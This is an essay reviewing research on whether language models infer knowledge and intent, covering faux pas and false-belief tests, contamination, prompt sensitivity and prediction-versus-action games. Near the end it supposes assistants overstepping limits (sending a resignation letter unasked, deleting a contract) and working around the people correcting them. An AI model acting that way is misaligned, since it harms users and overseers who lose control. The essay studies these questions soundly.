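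The rating scale also has no "cannot tell" option, the answer GPT-4 often gave about what the speaker in a faux pas story knew. People's average rating of 3.74 for intent to harm could mean that they suspected Dr Bauer, that they had no idea, or that half of them were sure he was spiteful and half were sure he wasn't. The story gives better grounds for being unsure than for being sure either way. By that standard, the models' mistake is overconfidence. Nothing in the story rules out spite, yet when Dr Bauer went to the compliance department, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rating for intent to harm was 1.16, close to the lowest possible.

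Researchers could measure accuracy without relying on popular opinion by using real cases in which letters or testimony later revealed a whistleblower's motive. They could show people and models only what observers knew at the time, ask how likely each motive was, and check the estimates against the later evidence.

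## Could memorised tests or prompt wording explain the scores?

Prompt wording explains a large part of some scores. GPT-4 went from about 60% to 100% on the faux pas stories when Strachan and colleagues asked only whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know the relevant fact. Memorisation probably explains less, because GPT-4 and Llama 2 did about as well on newly written faux pas stories as on published ones. But the new stories followed the same kind of plot, so a model could have learned the plot without memorising the text.

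### How a test reaches the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The children's faux pas stories have been in print since 1999, and researchers have put further copies online. Strachan and colleagues print Jill's story in full and add that the correct answer to the knowledge question is always "no". They also posted all their stories, including the ones they wrote in 2023, in a public archive with the scored answers. The 2023 stories were new to GPT-4, but the training data of a model trained after the paper appeared in May 2024 may include both the stories and the correct answers.

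Contamination can also happen after pretraining. *XToM* (2025), a multilingual test of theory of mind, notes that most existing tests are older than the models, so developers have probably used them in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira and colleagues say that models may also have been exposed through descriptions of clinical tests on websites and conversations with users. They argue that without access to a model's training data, nobody can show that theory of mind emerged in it by itself.

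Models can learn answer keys. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, knew how to score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Those questionnaires probably appear online far more often than the faux pas test does, so this doesn't show that models learned the answers to faux pas stories such as the one about Jill's curtains.

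Seeing test data in training doesn't guarantee a good score either. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One of the six theory-of-mind tests that Shapira and colleagues used comes from BIG-bench. GPT-4 got only 43% of it right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. However, OpenAI may not have trained GPT-4 on those particular questions.

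### Old stories against new ones

A model that has memorised a test should do better on its stories than on new stories of equal difficulty. Researchers can't be sure that two sets of stories are equally difficult, but they can use people's scores to estimate the difference:

memory advantage = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score).

Suppose people get 85% on the old stories and 90% on the new ones, while a model gets 60% on both. The new stories were 5 points easier for people, but the model scored no higher on them, so its estimated memory advantage is 0 − (−5) = 5 points. The estimate assumes that whatever makes a story easier for people also makes it easier for the model.

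Strachan and colleagues compared the ten published faux pas stories with their five new ones. People did slightly better on the new stories, GPT-3.5 did worse, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed no reliable difference. This is only weak evidence that the two models performed equally well on both sets. The Bayes factors were 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for Llama 2, which means the results are only 1.3 and 2.3 times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one. Llama 2 also got nearly every story right, so it had little room to do better on the old ones. Because people found the new stories easier, GPT-4's similar scores on both sets are compatible with a small advantage from having memorised the old ones.

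Fifteen stories are also too few. A researcher would need about 290 stories of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in score from 80% on old stories to 70% on new ones, at the usual significance threshold.

Strachan and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains GPT-3.5's lower score on the new stories, because the model did so badly on the old ones that it can hardly have known the answers. A simpler explanation is that a single story made the difference. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on every story but one, and if that story was among the ten old ones, it could have produced the whole gap.

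Memorisation can't explain GPT-4's low score on the faux pas test, since a model that had memorised the answers would reply "no" to the knowledge question, not "it is unclear". It could explain Llama 2's high score. Strachan and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 is biased towards answering "no", and a model could learn that bias from copies of the test, where the answer is always "no". There is no direct evidence that Llama 2 acquired the bias this way, but comparing its scores on old and new stories wouldn't show whether it did, because a model with this bias would do equally well on both.

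The irony test provides better evidence that GPT-4's good results do not come only from memorisation. It was the only one of the five tests whose items were not publicly available, and GPT-4 still did better than people.

### Asking a model to recite the test

Researchers can also look for memorised text directly. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test built from two older collections of theory-of-mind stories, used two such checks:

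1. Name the older collection and ask the model to produce an example from it, with the answer.
2. Give the model the first sentence of a story from the collection and ask for the next sentence.

The researchers ran each check 100 times for every model and collection. They compared the output with the real stories, first by computer and then by hand. They found no direct contamination but say they can't completely rule it out.

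A model that cannot recite a story may still have learned something from it that raises its score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Tests of the models' behaviour suggested that they had memorised 55.9% of the science and mathematics questions, about 38 percentage points more than a web search for the questions had indicated. The paper also distinguishes word-for-word memory from memory distributed over many related texts. Rewording a question is enough to stop a model from relying on word-for-word memory, but only entirely new material can reveal the distributed kind. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean examples from the same field.

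Comparing scores on public and hidden questions avoids some of these problems, because it measures how memorisation affects scores rather than whether a model can recite the test. SocialIQa, a test about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, has a hidden set of questions. Shapira and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven random samples of 100 questions from the public set and eleven from the hidden set. Neither model's scores differed significantly between the sets. The researchers call this inconclusive because the models may have trained on similar questions from elsewhere.

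*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reused the faux pas items from Strachan and colleagues and could not verify whether they were in its models' training data. The researchers were not very worried, because the scores were too low to suggest that the models were merely reproducing memorised answers. That reasoning does not apply to high scores, and Tong and colleagues have since found accuracies between 90% and 100% on many of the older kinds of question.

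### Learning the plot

Shapira and colleagues describe two stories that differ in almost every noun. In one, a bottle full of beer is labelled "wine", and Mark, who has never seen the bottle before, reads the label. In the other, a hard drive containing only audio files is labelled "video files", and a newly hired engineer reads the label. The sentences match almost one for one, so a model that has learned the answer for Mark can answer correctly about the engineer by substituting words.

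Strachan and colleagues' new stories likewise kept the logic of the originals and changed the content. In many faux pas stories, someone has just acquired or made something, and a friend criticises it without knowing whose it is. A model that had learned this plot could answer "no" for a new story about a haircut or a cake without weighing any evidence about what the friend knew.

Relying on a familiar plot can be reasonable, since people also know from experience that friends who insult new curtains usually haven't realised they are new. To find out whether a model is using anything beyond the plot, a researcher has to change a detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong. If Jill had phoned Lisa that morning to tell her about the new curtains, Lisa would know they were new. A model that still said she didn't know would be relying on the familiar plot and ignoring the phone call.

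Shapira and colleagues did this with false-belief stories. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. In one example, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move. That answer would be right in the standard version, where she leaves.

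GPT-4 scored 97.5% on a set of published false-belief stories, but 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object was on a container instead of in it. An older OpenAI model had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two variants. Newer models had therefore improved on the familiar stories while getting worse at some altered ones, which fits the idea that they had memorised the plot. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that newer models, trained to be cooperative, may treat every detail in a prompt as relevant and so give too much weight to a misleading one.

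But these failures don't show that GPT-4 lacked an ability that people have. Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories to 757 people, who also failed half of the variants. Some variants also test reasoning about the physical situation, such as what someone can see through glass. Shapira and colleagues write that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, but many people wouldn't meet that standard either.

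Strachan and colleagues also varied faux pas stories, in the experiment with Sophie and the sports car. GPT-4 answered "knew" more often when Sophie's remark implied that she knew whose car it was than when the remark was neutral, so it was not giving the usual answer regardless of the story. Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 44 faux pas and control stories and report that it passed 27%, compared with 30% for a program that always gives the most frequent answer, a difference of about one story. GPT-4's pass rate was low mostly because all four answers about a story had to be right. It answered 74% of the individual questions correctly, compared with 55% for the program.

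### Changing "Case 1" to "(A)"

Even a model that has never seen a test may answer according to the layout of the prompt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, measured this with dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The model chooses between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which differ in who dies. The researchers changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the order of the cases, and made other small changes, for 16 versions in total.

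| | Answers changed by new labels | Answers changed by swapping the cases | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 43.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 19.3% | 12.6% |

When the two cases swap places, a model that guessed at random would change its choice of case about half the time. Mistral changed its choice more often than that because it tended to stick to one label, and a model that always picks "Case 1" chooses a different case after every swap.

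The last column is a strict measure, because one deviation in 16 counts as a failure. If the changes in Llama 3.1 70B's answers had affected dilemmas at random, only about 2% would have kept the same answer throughout. The actual figure was 12.6%, which suggests that the model has a fairly firm answer to some dilemmas and almost none to others. Some of the changes are also due to chance, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, where even an identical prompt can produce different answers. The models were highly accurate across the different wordings when one option killed people and the other spared them, so they could follow the instructions, and the inconsistency came from the difficult choices.

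Oh and Demberg also found that an uneven arrangement of answers can make a model appear to have a moral preference. They were repeating an earlier study that had placed some kinds of outcome under "Case 1" about three times as often as under "Case 2", so a model that favoured one label would seem to favour saving certain people. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences almost completely reversed.

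Yes-or-no questions need a similar check. A researcher could ask "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" in one chat and "Was Lisa unaware that the curtains were new?" in another. Lisa didn't know, so the correct answers are "no" and then "yes", and a model that answers "no" both times has a bias towards "no". Asking whether she more likely knew or didn't know avoids the words "yes" and "no", but the order of the two options could affect the answer.

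The order of the stories can also matter. Strachan and colleagues gave all the items of a test in one chat, and on the irony test GPT-3.5 made more errors on early items than on later ones. The message history also helped ChatGPT stay consistent in 2023. Because a model that can see its earlier answers may adapt to the test or repeat itself, fifteen answers from one chat are not independent observations.

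### Who tells the story, and when the verdict comes

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used longer and more natural stories. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault, or gave no verdict. The table shows how often a change altered the verdict, averaged over the models.

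| Change | Verdicts altered |
|---|---|
| None (not all of three identical runs agreed) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

More than a fifth of the verdicts changed when the same instructions were moved to the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers use for standing instructions. Small edits to the story had no more effect than running the same prompt again.

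The effect of point of view is harder to interpret. The forum's readers usually side with the narrator, but the retellings left out the forum's vocabulary, so the models may no longer have treated the story as a forum post. People might also judge a story differently when someone else tells it. Without human verdicts on both versions, we can't tell how much of the 24.3% is a fault in the models.

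The 55% figure includes both real changes and sorting errors. When the models could reply freely, another model sorted their replies into the five verdicts, and two people who did the same sorting agreed on only 66% of a sample. The direction of the change is still informative. When not asked for a verdict, the models gave none in 21% of cases and blamed only the narrator in 9.2% of stories, down from 38.2%. GPT-4's "it is unclear" on the faux pas test may partly be the same behaviour, because models commit themselves more when the prompt requires it.

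These instabilities matter most for honest mistakes. When a model first blamed nobody, changes to the story altered its verdict 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it first blamed the other person. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. The new ending did not change what he did or why, though a reader could reasonably find him more self-righteous.

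Asking for reasons doesn't reliably solve the problem. Four models that reason before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQa when it answered with just a letter and 72% when it reasoned first, though reasoning raised its score on another test from 70% to 73%. Prompts that ask for only a number should also be tested with and without reasoning. Gemma rated Dr Bauer's motives with a single digit, and the rating might rise or fall if it had to give reasons first.

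### When a judgment ought to change

Some changes to a prompt should change the answer. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed details that matter to people. Their dilemmas ask whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the hostages the reader's own family.

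Most shifts among the 22 models made them 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the shifts were of similar size:

- 8.3 points when the story spelled out the benefits
- 10.5 points when it described the suffering vividly
- 12.2 points when it involved someone close

People responded most to relationships, while most models responded most to stated benefits. The models also often shifted on different dilemmas than people did. In the relationship versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts correlated with people's at only 0.09, and GPT-4o mini's at 0.28. But the survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from zero.

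The researchers designed the test so that layout could not produce these shifts. They collected 60 answers per version of a dilemma, using three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination. A model that always picks the first option breaks the rule in exactly half of its answers to every version, so its measured shift is zero and this pattern isn't mistaken for moral sensitivity. However, the average hides how much a single answer depends on the wording, which matters to someone who asks only once.

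A test of intent needs to vary both the facts of the story and the wording of the prompt. A model's answer should depend heavily on whether Jill told Lisa about the curtains, and hardly at all on whether the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)". If the labels affect the answer as much as what Jill told Lisa, the score is weak evidence of what the model can infer.

### A checklist for a sound test

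1. **Unseen plots.** Write stories whose plots appear in no published test, and include some that resemble a familiar plot but have a different answer. ChatGPT's mistake about Natalie's ring would not show up in a test made only of standard stories. Keep the stories offline until the testing is over.
2. **Balanced answers.** Include as many speakers who knew as speakers who didn't, and put the right answer in each position equally often. Otherwise a habit can earn a perfect score, as Llama 2's leaning towards ignorance nearly did, or look like a moral preference, as in the driverless-car dilemmas.
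3. **Several wordings.** Vary the labels, the order of the options, the place of the instructions and whether the model gives reasons first. Report the spread as well as the average, since moving the instructions alone altered 22.5% of the verdicts on the Reddit posts.
4. **Repeated runs.** Run each prompt several times in fresh chats, with one story per chat. Without the 8.3% disagreement between identical runs as a baseline, the 7.5% effect of small edits would have looked like sensitivity to trivial details. Separate chats also prevent order effects like GPT-3.5's on the irony test.
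5. **A human sample on the same items.** Give people every altered version, not just the originals. The altered false-belief stories looked like proof of a failing peculiar to models until 757 people failed half of the variants as well.

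## What would success or failure show about inferring intent?

A model that passes a well-controlled test can probably work out what a character in a story knew. A pass doesn't show that the model reached the answer as a person would, or that it would use the answer when deciding what to do. A failure often shows even less, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to inferring what characters know or intend.

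Getting from a pass to an ability takes four premises:

1. The model's answers are correct.
2. Memorised items, response bias and prompt wording do not explain them.
3. A reader could not answer the questions without representing what the speaker knew.
4. The ability carries over to cases that nobody has written up as a story.

Correctness is easiest to establish when a story states what someone saw or heard. It is harder for Jill's curtains, where the answer key turns "probably not" into "no", and there is no agreed key for the chairman's intention or Dr Bauer's motives. The argument therefore applies only to questions about knowledge, and those settle intent only when the person didn't know. If Lisa didn't know whose taste she was criticising, she can't have meant to insult that person. She may have been spiteful, tactless or joking if she did know, and a correct answer about her knowledge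 doesn't show which.

### Sixteen right answers for one task

Shortcuts are easier to rule out in false-belief stories, which are simpler than faux pas stories. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 11 models 40 such tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete one sentence in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of (the right answer is "popcorn"), and another in which she phones a friend to say what she has just found a bag full of ("chocolate").

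In three control versions, Sam has no false belief because she looks inside before reading the label, the label is accurate, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions, which made eight versions with two completions each. A model solved the task only if it got all 16 completions right. Choosing between the two foods at random would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts. Always answering as if Sam were wrong would fail the controls, and always repeating the label would fail when she had looked inside.

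GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. Two models of the previous generation solved 20%, and the oldest solved none. The models probably did not rely on memorised text, because a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, about when the models' training data ended. It is harder to rule out that they relied on familiar plots.

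Kosinski suggests that the ability emerged as a by-product of learning language. Text often describes people who believe different things, and a model that has to continue "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy" will do better if it keeps the three people's mental states apart. The preprint's abstract raised the possibility that theory of mind (ToM) itself had emerged. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), uses the more careful phrase "ToM-like ability". Kosinski doesn't claim to settle whether a machine can have theory of mind, but points out that a machine that behaves as if it does would be important anyway.

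That modest claim seems right about GPT-4 and stories like Sam's, but it doesn't extend to stories like Lisa's. Sam's mistake follows from what the story says she saw, whereas a reader has to infer Lisa's ignorance from her remark. Sam's story also doesn't involve any intent to harm.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied that passing isolated tasks is not enough. They compare the problem to animal research, in which psychologists first try to rule out simpler explanations and then build a case from many kinds of evidence. People who have a theory of mind wrote the training text and rated the models' answers, so a model might reproduce the pattern of their reasoning without doing any reasoning of that kind. Pang and colleagues want tasks with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects. They also think developers probably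 trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, though their main evidence is the sudden rise in scores.

### Sam fills the bag herself

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered stories from the first version of Kosinski's study, which had no true-belief controls. GPT-3.5 had passed the original stories and seemed to perform like a nine-year-old. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave, for the altered stories, to the completion that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. That completion is wrong in every row.

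| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it contains popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam put the popcorn in and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 put the probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket at 99%, even though Mark had moved it.

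Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. We shouldn't conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing multiplication, because someone who had learned the method could apply it to larger numbers.

But people who know long multiplication also get 213 × 261 wrong sometimes, so the kind of error matters too. Someone who forgets to carry a digit will usually get an answer close to the correct one, 55,593. GPT-3.5's errors don't look like such slips. It assigned each wrong answer a probability close to 100%, and each would have been right in the familiar version of the story. The result for the transparent bag was less solid. With a different final sentence, GPT-3.5 leaned towards popcorn, and Ullman had at first reported the opposite because of an accidental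 double space in the prompt.

Kosinski argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejects both conclusions, arguing that a test can be valid for children but not for machines because we have other reasons to think that a child who passes is reasoning about beliefs. Children learn from orders of magnitude less language than a model does, and their minds presumably resemble ours. Similarly, we can ignore a machine's recorded "have a nice day", although it would be rude to ignore a person who said it.

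This seems right about tests in general, since a spelling test is informative about a pupil but not about a dictionary. But it is hard to decide what would ever count in a machine's favour. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories because developers could train a model on them, and it would then pass without having learned anything general. If no list of passes can be convincing, the evidence has to come from how a model produces its answers.

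### Same answer, different process

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from different uses of "has theory of mind". Some researchers mean that a model gives the answers people give. Others mean that it also arrives at them by the same computation. Some mean more specifically that it has a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and uses that theory to infer the beliefs and desires behind an action. Each claim includes the one before it. Most favourable studies support only the weakest claim, and most sceptical ones challenge the stronger two.

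They illustrate this with the mirror test. An animal with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own head, which shows that it recognises its reflection. An engineer could build a robot that raises an arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but the test would still be reasonable for animals.

A model could use a similar shortcut on the faux pas stories by assuming that whoever insults a thing didn't know whose it was and whoever is friendly about it did. This rule gives the right answer for Lisa and passes both comparisons in the story of Jeremy's sports car, where Sophie either calls the car ugly or asks for a ride. The rule depends only on the tone of the remark, not on what Sophie had seen. To detect it, a researcher could keep the insult but change the background, so that Sophie has just quarrelled with Jeremy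 and watched him park. She would then know the car was his and probably mean the insult.

So a reader can answer many of these questions without representing what the speaker knew, and the third premise is false for most existing stories. The model's answers aren't worthless, though, because people may use such rules too. Hu and colleagues list several rival accounts of how people infer mental states, including one in which they infer them directly from visible features. We can require both people and models to change their answers when the speaker's knowledge changes and the remark stays the same.

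Hu and colleagues want tests of how a model computes its answers, partly because behaviour is easy to patch. They describe "training away", in which a developer keeps updating a model on the items it failed. This raises the score without changing the model's method, like adding lines to a multiplication table. Researchers who can use the model only through the developer's service can't tell that this has happened.

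Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite view in *Position*. They see no practical difference in whether a model contains anything like a theory, since it could predict people perfectly from another variable that always accompanies their beliefs. The disagreement matters when that variable and the beliefs no longer go together. A rule based on tone of voice works as long as insults come from ignorance, so anyone who relies on a model in unfamiliar cases needs to know whether it is using such a rule.

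### Switching off the units that respond to minds

Looking inside a model is one way to find out. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, studied whether theory of mind shares machinery with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Across 48 open models, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. In 20 of the models the researchers then used a method from brain imaging:

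1. Give the model stories that require theory of mind, such as one about a man whose keys someone has moved, and comparison stories that don't, such as one about an outdated bus timetable.
2. Find the units (single numbers in the output of a layer) whose activity differs most between the two sets, up to 1% of all units.
3. Set those units to zero and test the model again.
4. Do the same with an equal number of units that differ least, as a control.

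Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing the control units did. Scores on grammar and simple sentence inference did not clearly fall. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that models reuse the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics.

The effect is small once we subtract the control. On the scale of the study's statistical model, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25, and removing the control units lowered them by 0.19, so about three-quarters of the drop was unrelated to the selection. The ratio is nearly the same for pragmatics. Removing some of the selected units also hurt the models' ability to track where objects are. The shared mechanism may therefore track the people and things in a story rather than what anyone believes.

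The result for intent is negative. One of the four sets of stories came from the research by Young and colleagues on belief and outcome, which is also the source of the story about Grace and the white powder. Removing the units found with those stories did no more harm than removing the controls. Models may still have a mechanism for judging intent, because the method finds only units that respond strongly just before the answer.

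### Predicting Rock and not playing Paper

The last premise is that the ability carries over from stories to other situations. We assume that a person who can predict a friend's behaviour will also take it into account. Riemer and colleagues think most tests of language models wrongly assume the same of models. They call predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting to them "functional" theory of mind, and use Rock, Paper, Scissors to show that a model can have one without the other.

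Each model played 100 rounds against a partner that always made the same move, so a player who noticed the pattern could win almost every round. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted the partner's move, how many points per round it fell short of perfect play, and how many it would have fallen short if it had acted on its predictions. Random play falls short by 1 point per round on average.

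| | Correct predictions | Shortfall in actual play | Shortfall if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (chat version) | 92% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple counting program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted its partner's next move in 92% of rounds but still played only slightly better than chance. Llama 3 did not play perfectly even when the prompt included the partner's next move. Riemer and colleagues attribute these failures partly to long prompts, which by the end contained a hundred rounds of history.

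By contrast, DeepSeek's model, which reasons before answering, played very well but predicted badly. Its play was uneven, though, against partners whose moves depended on its own previous ones. It did well in a coordination game, but it fell short by 0.91 in Rock, Paper, Scissors and did far worse than the counting program in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

These games provide little evidence about mind-reading, because a partner that always plays Rock has no beliefs to infer and predicting it only requires continuing a list. They do show that a model can answer correctly about someone else without using that answer in its own choice. In the kidney study, models similarly held a patient responsible and then ignored this in the allocation. All the models that played these games are old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the objection, describing it as a gap between knowing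 and doing.

*DialToM* (2026) tries to build the distinction into a benchmark on conversations, with one set of tasks about the dialogue so far and another about how it will continue. Forecasting a conversation still seems to be literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definition, even though it is harder than labelling a feeling, because the model predicts what people will do and doesn't have to decide what to do itself.

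### What a failure leaves open

Psychologists distinguish competence (what someone is able to do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A wrong answer shows that a model lacks competence only if the model understood the story, knew the relevant everyday facts, and could express its inference in the form the question allowed. GPT-4's results on the reworded question suggest that it answered "not enough information" because the form of the original question kept it from expressing its inference.

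Models may fail Ullman's transparent bag task because they lack ordinary knowledge. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story in small steps to find where models went wrong. The models often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that stating this explicitly resolved many of the errors, and suggest that a system that has learned about plastic only from text may not make the connection. This would explain why GPT-4 solved most of Kosinski's tasks, in which Sam opens the bag and looks, but Shapira and colleagues found that it always failed when the container was transparent.

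It also weakens Pang and colleagues' proposal that attributing a false belief about a transparent container's contents is a sign that developers trained the model on such tests. A model that wasn't trained on them could make the same mistake by failing to infer that people can see what is inside.

Hu and colleagues use the term "auxiliary demands" for what a task requires beyond the ability it is meant to test. Children pass simplified false-belief tasks at ages when they fail the standard ones, so the standard tasks must require more than theory of mind. Written stories add another problem because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. In one altered story, a boss tells an engineer to ignore a wrong label, but the label is also described as confusing, and that description leads readers to expect the engineer to be confused.

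Every story requires something besides theory of mind, so this defence could excuse every failure. It is convincing only if the model answers correctly once the extra demand is removed, and removing it doesn't give the answer away. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* includes stories in which the character's belief is true, because a model that fails those too has probably just misunderstood the text. Stating in the story that Sam recognises the popcorn is a less clean remedy, because it leaves very little to infer about her belief.

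The value of a hidden ability depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues recommend tests that isolate one ability for scientists who want to understand a model, but consider the harshest tests acceptable for a product that could hurt someone. They also note that people attribute thoughts to others unprompted, even to triangles moving on a screen, while models often need a cue. GPT-4 reached the right conclusion about Lisa every time when researchers asked which possibility was more likely, but a user who has misunderstood something will not think to ask that.

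### Does the 2023 failure still count?

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, base a general theory of language models partly on the models' failure at a faux pas test. They argue that a model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and that the prompt steers it to the relevant ones. In their view, it can understand familiar material but can't apply what it has learned to a really new problem. They cite the 2023 scores of 0.4 for the best models and 0.82 for children, and suppose that the training data contain few patterns that help with such questions. The example remains in the paper's October 2026 revision, after first appearing in May 2025.

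The example was always weak evidence for the theory, and it no longer supports it. Bonial and colleagues read 0.4 as the share of stories in which the best models could pinpoint the faux pas, but that score required four correct answers per story, and one of the two models pinpointed the remark far more often. GPT-4 has since come close to people on some versions of the test. The explanation is also doubtful, because people who commit faux pas appear often in fiction and in online forum posts.

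The loss wouldn't necessarily refute the theory, since its supporters can attribute GPT-4's success to those same familiar plots. Bonial and colleagues say it would count against them if a model kept applying its knowledge after researchers had changed the context so that no pattern from training could help. The faux pas variants published so far don't change the context that much. The theory looks weaker outside social reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann mention language models' gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new every year. Bonial and colleagues limit their claim to models that work with text alone, without tools or feedback, so it wouldn't cover many current systems even if it were true.

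Keller and Eisenmann reject the common argument that a system trained to predict the next word can't be doing more than matching patterns. A simple training goal doesn't limit how complicated the means of reaching it become. They are equally wary of treating a human-like answer as proof of a human-like mind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* suggests asking which tasks a model performs reliably rather than whether it has a mind, and the first question is the better one for anyone deciding whether to use a model.

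### Mistaken instructions and unwelcome corrections

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, asked in IEEE Spectrum why it matters whether a program answers these tests as people do, and what we can learn from its answers about its uses or dangers. One answer is that people sometimes give AI systems mistaken instructions.

Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a tax return and may want an adviser, a completed form or an explanation. A wrong guess here wastes a little time, but wrong guesses do more harm when the system can act by itself. If a user complains bitterly about their boss, an assistant with access to email might send a letter of resignation when the user only wanted a clearer brief. Street adds that people misread one another even when they can see faces and hear voices, which a text-only system can't do.

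Some mistaken instructions have the structure of a faux pas. Suppose someone tells an assistant to delete a folder of old drafts, and the folder also contains the only copy of a signed contract. The instruction is harmful, but the person most likely doesn't know about the contract. An assistant that infers this will mention the contract before deleting anything. An assistant that follows the instruction literally will destroy the contract, and one that suspects sabotage may refuse or raise an alarm.

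Corrections need more care, because someone who reverses what the system did may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and want something else. A system that treats every unwelcome correction as a misunderstanding will end up working around the people who are supposed to be in charge of it. If it never suspects a misunderstanding, it will carry out their mistakes. Asking is usually easy, so inferring intent is most useful for deciding when to ask and least suitable as a reason to override someone. Even a correct inference doesn't settle what the system should do, since, as Street points out, a user may really want to hurt somebody.

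### Cases without an author

The third use is judging conduct, for example when a company has a model sort complaints or flag suspicious payments. This use resembles the test stories least.

The writer of a vignette includes what the reader needs. If nobody in the story tells Lisa about the curtains, the reader can conclude that nobody told her. The lack of a record in a company's files is much weaker evidence that someone wasn't told something, because the conversation may have taken place in a corridor. When the files do contain the evidence, it may be one message among thousands.

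A vignette also has a reliable narrator. If the story says Grace believes the powder is sugar, then she does. In an investigation, that belief is Grace's own claim, which she would make whether or not it was true, and her friend's family may be just as sure of the opposite. The choice of narrator also affects models' answers, as the retold Reddit posts showed.

Finally, real cases provide no certain answer to check a model's judgement against. A conviction shows what a court could prove, and a confession may be false or part of a bargain. Some research avoids this problem by setting up the behaviour itself. In the interrogations that Markowitz and Levine used, the researchers knew who had cheated. Gemini 1.5 Flash classified so many people as liars that its accuracy fell steeply when the proportion of liars was realistic.

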